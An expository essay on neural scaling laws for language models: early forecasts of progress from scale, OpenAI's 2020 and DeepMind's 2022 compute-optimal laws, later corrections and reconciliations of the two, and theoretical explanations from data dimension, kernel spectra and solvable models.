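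GPT-2 gave OpenAI evidence that useful abilities could improve as loss fell. The GPT-2 paper contained no formula for the loss and did not explain why the abilities appeared. The first scaling laws for such models followed in January 2020.

### Forecasts from hardware

Other people had been predicting success from scale for decades without measuring any learning curves. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so he put its power at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He extended the trend in computer prices and predicted that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s. He also argued that AI improves about as fast as researchers get access to better hardware.

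Moravec's hardware forecast was good, since gaming graphics cards reached about 10¹⁴ operations per second around 2020, at least for low-precision arithmetic. But he estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, and training takes far more. At six operations per parameter per token, GPT-3 needed about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would take a machine of that speed about a hundred years. A developer could not have used the estimate to work out how much text to collect or how large a network to train.

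In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this by about 2020 and a machine to pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation, by 2029. Computers at that price fell short by a factor of a hundred or more. His date for the Turing test looks much better. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations, although Kurzweil's own bet requires two-hour interviews. However, he expected the software to come largely from studying the brain, not from predicting text.

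### Belief in larger networks

In December 2014, Ilya Sutskever, later a founder of OpenAI, told the audience at a machine learning conference that with a large data set and a very big neural network, "success is guaranteed". He had just presented a network of 384 million parameters that translated English into French.

Sutskever argued that because neurons are slow, anything a person can do in a tenth of a second must take only a few sequential steps. If artificial neurons are similar enough to real ones, a large network with ten layers should be able to do it too. Like the universal approximation theorems, this argument gives a reason to think that suitable weights exist, but it also suggests a practical network size. Sutskever had learned from experience that training would find those weights. He was right that larger networks would perform better, and he said so earlier and more publicly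 than almost anyone, but he did not say how quickly performance would improve with size. Ten years later he told the same conference that pretraining as we know it would end, because there is only one internet to learn from.

In his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, used history to argue that general methods that can use more computation, namely search and learning, eventually outperform programs built on human knowledge by a large margin. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building such knowledge into their programs, which helped at first. He attributed the eventual success of general methods to the steady fall in the price of computation.

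Sutton's lesson generalizes from past cases. He did not specify how much performance would improve with more computation, or when, and the word "eventually" makes his claim hard to refute. Language models fit the lesson well in that they replaced systems built on many hand-written grammar rules. But they also depend on an enormous amount of human writing, and Sutton himself has doubted that they are a good example. In 2025 he said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

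The most explicit version came from Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, just after the GPT-3 paper of May 2020. Gwern's "scaling hypothesis" holds that once developers have a network design that scales, they can get increasingly sophisticated behaviour simply by training larger versions on more data. Gwern proposes that a network first learns whatever lowers the loss most easily. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern explains that a GPT model memorizes a huge number of facts before it becomes worthwhile to learn reasoning, because facts help predict far more tokens than reasoning does. This explains why abilities might arrive late, but it does not predict the loss at which any of them will appear.

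Two years later, Gwern concluded that the hypothesis had held up and that "the curves have not bent". Gwern attributed the progress since the mid-2010s almost entirely to hardware and better use of it, and argued that many older papers had the right idea but lacked the data and computation to make it work, so a small improvement to a conventional network would beat them. Gwern also made forecasts for the next two years and beyond, and later graded some of them. The worst miss was the prediction that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, since ChatGPT was released a few months later. A guess that larger vision models would stop misclassifying adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause errors, remained unproven in 2025. A more tentative guess, that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden leap,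 has held up well. When Gwern made it in 2022, a program had already solved a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal.

Gwern's memory of how researchers received GPT-3 is a useful check on claims of foresight. Gwern recalls that many at first dismissed the model as a colossal waste for moderate gains on benchmarks. Within about half a year, some said they had predicted it all along and that anyone could have got the result by extrapolating. Gwern also recalls that even in 2022, the overwhelming majority of deep learning researchers had no interest in scaling.

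## The fitted laws of 2020 and 2022 and their corrections

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first scaling laws for GPT-style models in January 2020. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text, taken from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Rosenfeld and colleagues had varied network size and data four months earlier, but with much less text. Kaplan's group also measured the effect of compute, so they could advise developers on how to use a compute budget. Two years later, DeepMind ran similar experiments and gave different advice.

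### Three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues isolated the effect of network size by training each network on the full collection until its loss had almost stopped falling. To measure the effect of data, they trained one large network on smaller and smaller parts of the collection, stopping each run when the loss on new text no longer improved. To measure the effect of compute, they picked the network size with the lowest loss at each compute budget.

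| Quantity | Exponent | Loss left after doubling it | Increase needed to lower the loss by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 95% | 4 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 94% | 3 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 97% | 8 times |

A power law fitted the data much better than a logarithm. The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of the 48-layer GPT-2 design. The older LSTM design predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as a transformer but did worse on later tokens, where a long context helps.

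The paper contained a little theory, which its authors used to choose a formula for the joint effect of size and data:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D),

where N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D are fitted constants. They wanted a formula with three properties. Changing the vocabulary should only multiply the loss by a constant. With unlimited data or an unlimited network, the formula should reduce to one of the simple power laws. And for a network of fixed size, the loss should approach its limit in proportion to 1/D, because sampling noise shrinks at that rate. This is the rate that Amari had derived for fixed networks. Kaplan and colleagues considered the argument for it fairly weak and relied mainly on the formula's good fit. Nothing in the three properties determines the values of α_N and α_D, which had to come from experiments.

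### Much larger models, little more text

For the advice on compute, the group used a different formula, based on the number of updates to the network during training, S:

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76.

The term for training has an exponent ten times as large as the term for size, so a little more training removes most of the loss that training can remove, while the size term shrinks very slowly. After allowing for the number of tokens processed in each update, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that the best network size grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should use a network 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. In the paper's words, "Big models may be more important than big data." The paper also recommended stopping training while the loss is still about 10% above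 the value it would eventually reach, and estimated that this would take 65% less compute than the usual practice of training almost to the end.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 the same year, and its paper cites the scaling laws as the reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) also describes the law as influential in setting GPT-3's size. For GPT-3's compute budget, the 2020 law gives roughly 310 billion parameters and 170 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The smaller model was a reasonable compromise, since OpenAI estimated that a model 0.6 times the ideal size needs only 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

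GPT-3 also tested how far the earlier power law could be extrapolated. OpenAI trained eight models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and the loss stayed close to the power law for another two orders of magnitude in compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) reports that Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both at OpenAI in 2020, credit the discovery of scaling laws with leading them to build much larger systems. Unlike the results of Shannon, Solomonoff or Amari, these curves clearly influenced a decision to build a larger language model.

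Other developers also enlarged their networks without adding text. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, on 270 billion.

### The Chinchilla experiments

In March 2022 a DeepMind group reported that these models were far too large for the compute spent on them. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

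- **Training curves.** They trained each size of network for four different lengths of time. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss. The best size grew as C^0.50.
- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine budgets and trained networks of many sizes with each. A very small network has too few parameters and a very large one sees too little text, so a graph of loss against size is a valley. They fitted a parabola to each valley to find its lowest point. The best size grew as C^0.49.
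- **A formula for the loss.** They fitted one equation to the final losses of all these runs and calculated the best size from it. It grew as C^0.46.

All three results mean that the network and its training text should grow at about the same rate. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, the 2020 law gives a network of 4.7 billion parameters and the training-curve method gives 2.9 billion. The group trained networks of roughly these two sizes, and the smaller one had the lower loss.

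The large-scale test used about as much compute as Gopher's training. The group trained a network called Chinchilla, with only 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's number, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 collections of text used to compare them. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. Because it has a quarter of the parameters, Chinchilla also needs only about a quarter of Gopher's compute to run per token.

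The comparison was somewhat confounded because Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm and stored its parameters more precisely. Together, these changes lowered the loss in a smaller network. But the same advice had already produced the better network at 10²¹ operations, where the two networks differed only in size and amount of text.

### Deriving the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues used this formula:

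L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

E stands for the entropy rate. The second term is the extra loss of the best possible network with N parameters. The third is the extra loss from training a network of that size on only D tokens, in one pass. This is a standard way to divide error in statistics.

A developer with a budget C can choose N, but then D must be C/(6N). The loss therefore depends only on N:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−a) + B·(6N/C)^b.

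As N grows, the middle term falls and the last one rises. At the lowest point the slope is zero:

−a·A·N^(−a−1) + b·B·(6/C)^b·N^(b−1) = 0.

Multiplying by N and moving one term to the other side gives

a·A·N^(−a) = b·B·(6N/C)^b.

At this point, a network 1% larger would gain exactly as much from its extra parameters as it would lose from having 1% less text. Collecting the powers of N gives

N^(a+b) = (aA/bB)·(C/6)^b,

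and therefore

N = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b))·(C/6)^(b/(a+b)).

The best network size grows as C^(b/(a+b)). Since D = C/(6N), the amount of text grows as C^(a/(a+b)). Substituting both into the loss shows that its excess over E falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)).

The derivation is exact, but it does not determine the values of a and b. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that existing theorems suggested 1/2 for both, although the theorem about network size covered only two-layer networks. Their fit gave 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b.

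| Source of the exponents | a | b | Best size grows as | Excess loss left after 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 0.50 | 0.50 | C^0.50 | 32% |
| Fit published in 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | C^0.45 | 49% |
| Corrected fit of 2024 | 0.35 | 0.37 | C^0.51 | 44% |

The theorems, like the calculation from Amari's law, overstate how quickly the loss falls but give almost the right split, which here depends only on the ratio of the two exponents.

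### An error in the 2022 fit

The corrected exponents come from *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research group Epoch AI (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). The group did not have DeepMind's data, so they read the size, compute and loss of about 240 models from the positions and colours of the dots on a graph. The published formula fitted these points badly.

The replicators had also been suspicious of the precision of Hoffmann and colleagues' result, which put the exponent for the best model size between 0.454 and 0.455. They estimated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably used fewer than 500.

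They found two causes. DeepMind had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which sounds harmless but raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More importantly, the fitting program had averaged the errors of the data points instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit, as the DeepMind authors confirmed. The new fit was

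L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's scale, but DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, in agreement with the other two methods. For Gopher's compute budget, the corrected formula gives about 72 billion parameters, almost exactly Chinchilla's size, so the correction strengthened the 2022 advice.

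The new formula also gives a rough estimate of how much extra compute models used because of the earlier advice. The last column compares the compute each model used with what a well-divided budget would have needed to reach the same loss.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Compute used, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1.7 | 1.6 times |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 1.1 | 2.0 times |
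| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 0.5 | 3.0 times |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 20 | 1.0 times |

These figures are only approximate, because they are accurate only if DeepMind's fit also applies to other companies' text and network designs. They suggest that the mistake did fairly little harm for GPT-3 and more as developers kept enlarging their networks. They also leave out the cost of running an oversized model, which has since led many developers to train smaller networks on even more text than is optimal under the 2022 law.

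### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the network is. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, which reduces the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for nearly all their models, lowering the rate over about 130 billion tokens. They estimated the result of a short run from the loss partway through a long one, when the learning rate was still high. A run planned to be short would have ended with a lower loss, so short runs looked worse than they were. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made larger networks seem more useful than more text. Kaplan and colleagues had tested various schedules on a network of 3 million parameters and found that the choice hardly mattered, but they had compared losses at the end of training, not partway through.

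The explanation was plausible, but DeepMind had not tested whether changing the schedule would change the exponent. Two groups tested this in 2024, and both found that the change had little effect on the exponent.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed to the way OpenAI had counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because the curves for networks of different depths then lined up better. By Pearce and Song's formula, the embedding adds only about 47 million parameters to a network with a billion others, but it adds nearly 5 million to a network with a million others, so the count omits most of the smaller network.

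To measure the effect of leaving out the embeddings, as OpenAI had done, Pearce and Song used DeepMind's loss formula to simulate 20 networks in OpenAI's range of sizes. Without the embeddings, the best size appeared to grow with compute C as C^0.78 using the corrected constants, or C^0.74 using the published ones, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They also trained five tiny networks, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching from a single learning-rate schedule to one matched to each run's length raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas DeepMind's explanation implies it should have fallen.

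Porian and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text and networks of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first imitated OpenAI's procedure, then changed one thing at a time.

| Change (each row keeps the previous changes unless stated) | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's procedure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
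| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the other settings for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting value is higher than 0.73 because OpenAI's raw measurement was 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it to 0.73 by correcting for the number of tokens per update.

The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In OpenAI's models, this layer shared its parameters with the embedding, so OpenAI left out its compute as well. In the 2024 reproduction, omitting this layer understated the compute by about 10% for the larger networks and 90% for the smallest.

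The warmup is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. OpenAI used the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every network. At 20 tokens per parameter, a network of 10 million parameters should finish training after 200 million tokens, long before the warmup ends. Small networks therefore needed extra text to get through the warmup, which inflated the amount of text they seemed to need and made that amount appear to grow too slowly with the compute budget.

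The remaining gap came mainly from the number of tokens per update. OpenAI used about half a million, so a small network received only a few hundred updates in a short run.

All these mistakes have less effect as networks grow, so they distorted the slope of the line that Kaplan and colleagues fitted and then extended to much larger models.

By the time Weng (2026) reviewed the subject in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* in June 2026, the leading explanation for the disagreement was that the groups had counted parameters differently. In July, Diogo Almeida, who had worked on training language models at OpenAI when the company published the law, disputed this in a blog post, *Scaling Laws, Honestly*. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, Almeida wrote that the original law was wrong because of a bug. In this account, OpenAI had given every model the same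 budget of about 130 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate towards zero at the end, which flattened the learning curves and made it seem that the networks had nothing more to gain from extra text.

Almeida's explanation is close to the one DeepMind gave in 2022, but experiments from 2024 count against the learning-rate schedule as the main cause of the difference between OpenAI's and DeepMind's exponents. In the reproduction by Porian and colleagues, the best run for each compute budget used less than 10 billion tokens. At that point a schedule of 130 billion tokens has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%, so the flattening at the end of the schedule could not have affected the result. They also got DeepMind's exponent with a learning rate that never fell after the warmup. Their imitation of OpenAI's published procedure gave nearly OpenAI's exponent, so no hidden programming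 error is needed to explain it. Almeida may still be right that OpenAI's schedule was poor, because lowering the learning rate at the right time does reduce the loss, but doing so has little effect on the best division of compute between model size and training data.

### How secure the 2022 law is

Several later tests have supported equal growth. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) alters DeepMind's analysis in various ways and concludes that the advice is robust. DeepMind had repeated the fixed-budget experiment on other text, getting exponents of 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for computer code.

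The exact numbers are less certain. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of how hard scaling laws are to estimate, cites a March 2026 paper by Czech and colleagues that found systematic biases in DeepMind's use of parabolas. The derivation above shows how such a bias can arise. The valley, plotted against the logarithm of N, is symmetrical near its lowest point only if a and b are equal. Otherwise, one side is steeper, and the lowest point of a fitted parabola is slightly off from the valley's. The effect should be small with the corrected exponents, which are nearly equal.

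Even the form of the equation is open to question. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of the 2020 and 2022 laws. On one collection of training runs, both this formula and DeepMind's fitted the full data well and had similar errors on distant extrapolations. But when they were fitted to only a selection of the runs, DeepMind's formula had about six times the error on those extrapolations (9.8 against 1.6). A formula can therefore fit existing models well and still predict larger ones poorly.

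### Why nobody noticed for two years

The 2020 law predicted the loss of larger models well but was a poor guide to building them. When Porian and colleagues plotted the lowest loss against compute, the curve from OpenAI's procedure almost coincided with the curve from their fully corrected procedure. OpenAI's small models had needlessly high losses, but OpenAI had also undercounted their compute, and the two errors nearly cancelled. A developer who checked new models against OpenAI's curve would have seen no sign of a problem.

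Nobody could have found the mistake from GPT-3's agreement with the curve either, because all eight GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens. The comparison did not include a smaller network trained on more text with the same compute, and someone had to train one to discover that it would do better.

In the 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues calculated that avoiding overfitting requires the text to grow as C^0.54, but they advised letting it grow only as about C^0.26. This mismatch was a warning, and it causes the contradiction between their laws at about 1.7 nats, a loss they thought might mark the point where a model had learned everything that text can teach. Their formula for L(N, D) also suggests that the text should grow faster than they advised. With C = 6ND, the formula gives the lowest loss when the network grows as C^0.56 or C^0.58, depending on which of their two data exponents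 one uses. Both values are much closer to DeepMind's result than to the 0.73 they recommended. But they had reason not to use the formula this way, because they had measured the effect of data by letting networks reread a limited text until they stopped improving, whereas C = 6ND assumes a single pass through D tokens.

A theory that derived both formulas from the same assumptions could have shown which one to trust. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that without a theory behind their scaling laws, "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted". Theorists have since derived equal growth of model size and training data in simplified settings. Porian and colleagues cite two such results from 2024, one for a form of linear regression with random features and one for data generated by a two-layer network. Both give an exponent of 0.5, which DeepMind had already measured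 in 2022.

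## Explanations from the shape of the data, 2020 to 2024

Kaplan and colleagues had measured their exponents but could not explain them. In April 2020, three months after the first scaling laws, Sharma and Kaplan proposed in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that the exponent for network size depends on the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Their proposal was an explanation of existing measurements, but it also made predictions that they could test.

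Suppose a set of photographs of a chair, each with a million pixels, differ only in the camera's position on a circle around the chair. One angle then determines every pixel, so the photographs lie along a curve in a space with a million dimensions, one for each pixel. Mathematicians call such a curve, or a surface of any dimension, a manifold. Its intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it, which is one for these photographs.

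### Why the exponent would be 4/d

Suppose a network has to learn a smooth function of d numbers, each between 0 and 1. Sharma and Kaplan's argument has four steps:

1. Cut the space into s^(−d) small cubes of side s, each with the same number of parameters, so that s is proportional to N^(−1/d).
2. Within each cube, approximate the function by a linear formula. The error comes from the function's curvature, so it is proportional to s².
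3. The loss depends on the square of the error, so it is proportional to s⁴. This also holds for cross-entropy when the errors are small.
4. Replacing s by N^(−1/d) gives an excess loss proportional to N^(−4/d).

Many networks compute functions made of linear pieces, because they are built from ReLUs, a common type of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Precision Machine Learning* extends the argument to curved pieces. If each piece is a polynomial of degree n, the 4 becomes 2(n + 1).

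The mathematics is the same as for the older approximation rates, except that d is now the intrinsic dimension instead of the number of inputs. Sharma and Kaplan conjectured that the argument for cubes extends to real networks. They also expected the exponent to be at least 4/d, because a function with a simple structure can be easier to learn than a typical one.

The theory would explain why power laws continue over such a wide range. Halving the side of the cubes takes 2^d times as many parameters, or about 10¹⁵ times as many if d is 50, so a network can grow enormously while the cubes shrink only a little. The theory would also explain why LSTMs and transformers have similar exponents, if both learn the same manifold in the data.

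### Testing the theory

Sharma and Kaplan measured d separately, because the theory would be circular if d could only be inferred from the exponent. They recorded the outputs of a trained network's last hidden layer for thousands of inputs and treated each set of outputs as a point in space. For every point, they compared the distances to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, a fraction 2^(−d) of the points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. That is a quarter of the points on a two-dimensional surface and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The method is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates d above that.

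They first trained student networks of many sizes to imitate random teacher networks with 2 to 19 inputs. The table compares the measured dimension with the one implied by the exponent α for a few cases.

| Data | Measured dimension | Dimension implied by the exponent, 4/α |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with 3 inputs | 2.98 | 3.3 |
| Teacher with 6 inputs | 5.31 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR10 images (measured by other groups) | about 8 | about 8 |
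| Text, smallest GPT-2 | more than 90 | 53 |

A more demanding test used a teacher that added two functions of three inputs each. The measured dimension was about six, but a student can learn the two functions separately, so the theory predicted the exponent for three dimensions, and the measured exponent matched. Changing the loss from the square of the error to other powers also changed the exponent as predicted.

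Sharma and Kaplan's own small networks fitted the theory well on CIFAR10, but the power laws were less clear on three other image collections. The CIFAR10 figures in the table combine an exponent and a dimension from different networks, so their agreement is only suggestive.

For language, 4/d was a poor estimate of the scaling exponent. A dimension of 90 gives an exponent of 0.044, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.076. With the smaller exponent, lowering the loss by 10% would take about 11 times as many parameters, rather than four times as many. The measured exponent is consistent with the theory, which treats 4/d as a minimum, but Sharma and Kaplan wrote that equality would have been more exciting. They also measured a dimension of only about 7 within a single passage of 1,024 tokens, which suggests that one number may not describe text at all scales.

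The mismatch grows if we allow for the entropy rate. The theory concerns only the excess loss above that rate, but the exponent of 0.076 describes the whole loss. The corrected fit to DeepMind's data gives an exponent of about 0.35 for the excess, which implies a dimension of about 11. The measured dimension is above 90, so the theory's minimum exponent is correct but too low to be of much use for language.

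### Two limits on learning

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, by Bahri, Dyer and colleagues including Kaplan and Sharma, extended the theory to the amount of data. The paper, released in 2021 and published in a journal in 2024, distinguishes two ways in which a shortage of data or parameters can raise the loss.

In the variance-limited case, the shortage adds only random variation. A small network with plenty of data is close to the best it can do, and the remaining gap depends on which examples were in the sample. That gap shrinks as 1/D, the rate Amari had derived. Similarly, a very wide network trained on a few examples depends slightly on its random starting weights, and this effect shrinks as one over the width.

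In the resolution-limited case, the network cannot divide the manifold finely enough. With D examples spread over d dimensions, the typical distance from a new case to the nearest training example is proportional to D^(−1/d). More examples therefore shrink the gaps the same way more parameters shrink the cubes.

| What grows | What stays fixed | What limits learning | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
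| Data | A small network | Random variation between samples | 1 |
| Width | A small data set | Random starting weights | 1 |
| Data | A very large network | Gaps between examples | about 4/d |
| Parameters | A very large data set | Size of the pieces | about 4/d |

The exponents of 1 are universal, meaning they depend on neither the data nor the network's design. They apply to the gap between the loss and the limit set by the fixed resource. The other two exponents depend on the data. For these, the proof shows only that the loss falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d), or the equivalent for parameters, which is less than the table suggests. The paper argued that 4/d is typical for smooth functions.

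The experiments strongly supported the universal exponents. Networks with about a thousand parameters and much more data had data exponents close to 1. Networks between 64 and 11,585 units wide, trained on 100 images, also had width exponents close to 1. This held for several image collections, network designs and loss functions.

In the resolution-limited case, students of random teachers again followed 4/d for both data and parameters, but the relationship was less clear for real images. In another experiment, the researchers merged the 100 classes of an image collection into broader categories. The exponent for data stayed the same, but it changed considerably when they added noise to the images. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the images than on the classification task. This is encouraging for language models, which have to predict many different things from the same kind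 of text, but Bahri and colleagues did not test language.

### Wide networks and fixed features

To replace these rough arguments with exact calculations, theorists turned to kernel methods. A kernel method predicts by adding up features of the input, each multiplied by an adjustable weight:

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

The kernel is a function that measures how similar the features of two inputs are. The features φ stay fixed, and training changes only the weights. With squared error, the best weights solve a set of linear equations, so theorists can calculate the whole learning curve.

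An ordinary neural network changes its features as it learns. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler proved that this change becomes negligible if the layers are extremely wide and the starting weights have a suitable scale. So many weights then contribute to the output that each has to move only slightly to fit the data. Over such small movements, the output is almost a linear function of the weights:

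f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σ (θ_j − θ_j⁰) ∂f/∂θ_j.

Here f₀ is the output before training, θ_j is the j-th weight, θ_j⁰ is its starting value, and the derivatives are evaluated at the starting weights. These derivatives act as fixed features, one for each weight. In this limit, a theory of kernel methods therefore also applies to neural networks.

### From feature strengths to a learning curve

A feature's strength is how much it varies across the data. If we recombine the features so that they are uncorrelated, then list their strengths from largest to smallest, we get the spectrum. Suppose the spectrum follows a power law, so that the i-th feature has strength i^(−(1+α)), and suppose the correct answer gives every feature equal weight and contains no noise.

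Each training example supplies one equation for the unknown weights. With D examples, training can determine about D weights, and it finds roughly those of the D strongest features. The loss comes from the features it has not learned:

L(D) ≈ Σ_{i>D} i^(−(1+α)) ≈ ∫_D^∞ x^(−(1+α)) dx = D^(−α)/α.

The loss is therefore a power law with exponent α. For a network with N features and unlimited data, the same calculation gives N^(−α). Other spectra give other curves. If there were only a thousand features, all equally strong, the loss would fall in a straight line and reach zero at a thousand examples. If each feature were half as strong as the one before, every new example would halve the loss.

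Training doesn't separate the features this neatly, but Bahri and colleagues obtained the same exponent with a more careful calculation from statistical physics. The approximation by Sollich and Halees gives nearly the same exponent when α is small, even though it allows for noise in the answers.

The spectrum also connects this calculation to the dimension of the data. By a theorem that goes back to Hermann Weyl in 1912, if a kernel on a d-dimensional manifold has t derivatives, the strength of its i-th feature must fall at least as fast as i^(−(1+t/d)). If the strengths fall at exactly that rate, α equals t/d, so a high dimension again means a small exponent.

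Much of this theory was older than the scaling laws. By 2005 Andrea Caponnetto and Ernesto De Vito had derived how fast the error of kernel methods falls with more data, based on the spectrum and how strongly the answer depends on the weak features. In 2019 Stefano Spigler, Mario Geiger and Matthieu Wyart related the learning curves of kernel methods to the dimension of the data.

### Limited data and limited size together

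In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) measured the spectra of CIFAR10 images and Wikipedia text, with each token of text turned into a list of 768 numbers. Both spectra roughly followed a power law from about the tenth feature onwards.

They then built a model in which the data have M hidden features with a power-law spectrum. The learner sees N random mixtures of these features and T training examples. When M is much larger than both N and T, and the learner penalizes large weights by the right amount, the loss is close to

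L = L₀(1/N + 1/T)^α,

where L₀ is a constant. This is the formula that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted to language models, except that size and data have the same exponent. The network and the data should therefore grow at the same rate. Starting from N = T, even an infinitely large network would lower the loss only as much as doubling both N and T.

The model also shows how a scaling law could end. Without noise, if the learner has more than M mixtures, the loss drops to zero when the number of examples reaches M. With noise, the loss eventually falls as 1/T. Nobody had seen either change in a language model by 2022, and Maloney and colleagues asked experimenters to try to measure M for language. An unexpected change in the exponent might mean that a language model had reached this limit. But their calculation assumes that training continues until the weights are the best possible, so it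 doesn't predict how much compute training takes.

### Adding training time

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, added the length of training. Gradual training learns strong features first. If the k-th feature has a strength of k^(−b), learning it takes a time proportional to k^b, so after t steps the network has learned about the first t^(1/b) features. Suppose the loss that remains after learning the first k features is proportional to k^(−α). With plenty of data, the two limits on the loss are then

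N^(−α) from the size of the network, and t^(−α/b) from the length of training.

Compute is proportional to Nt, so the rule for dividing a budget between two power laws gives

N ∝ C^(1/(1+b)), t ∝ C^(b/(1+b)), and loss ∝ C^(−α/(1+b)).

The exponent α affects how quickly the loss falls, but the best way to divide the budget depends only on b. If b is 1, network size and training time should grow by the same factor. If b is 2, a budget 1,000 times larger should go to a network 10 times larger, trained for 100 times as many steps.

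Bordelon and colleagues saw support for b > 1 in DeepMind's 2022 results, which suggested that training text should grow slightly faster than the network. That support has weakened since the fit to those results was corrected. In the published fit, the best network size grows as C^0.45, which would require a b of about 1.2. The corrected fit gives C^0.51, which removes the difference in growth and suggests that b is close to 1.

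*Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (2024), by Licong Lin and colleagues, proves a matching result for learners that see each example once. If every feature matters equally, the excess loss is proportional to N^(−(b−1)) + D^(−(b−1)/b), which gives the same division of compute. Extra parameters do no harm here because a single pass of gradual training fits so little noise that the loss this adds stays smaller than the other two terms.

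Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) studied a similar model with two complications in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*. Training on a few examples at a time adds noise to every update, and mixing the features at random can make some of them slow to learn. They found four main patterns, each with a different balance between these effects and the size of the network. Which pattern appears depends on the spectrum and on how much the answer relies on weak features.

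Over a large range of conditions, the best network size grows as C^0.5, as in DeepMind's experiments, whatever the exact spectrum. The loss exponent still varies within this range. The group checked the theory by simulating networks of 200 to 12,800 parameters. Using two of DeepMind's methods, they found that the best size grew as C^0.508 by one and C^0.525 by the other. The loss fell with an exponent of 0.648, compared with a predicted 0.643.

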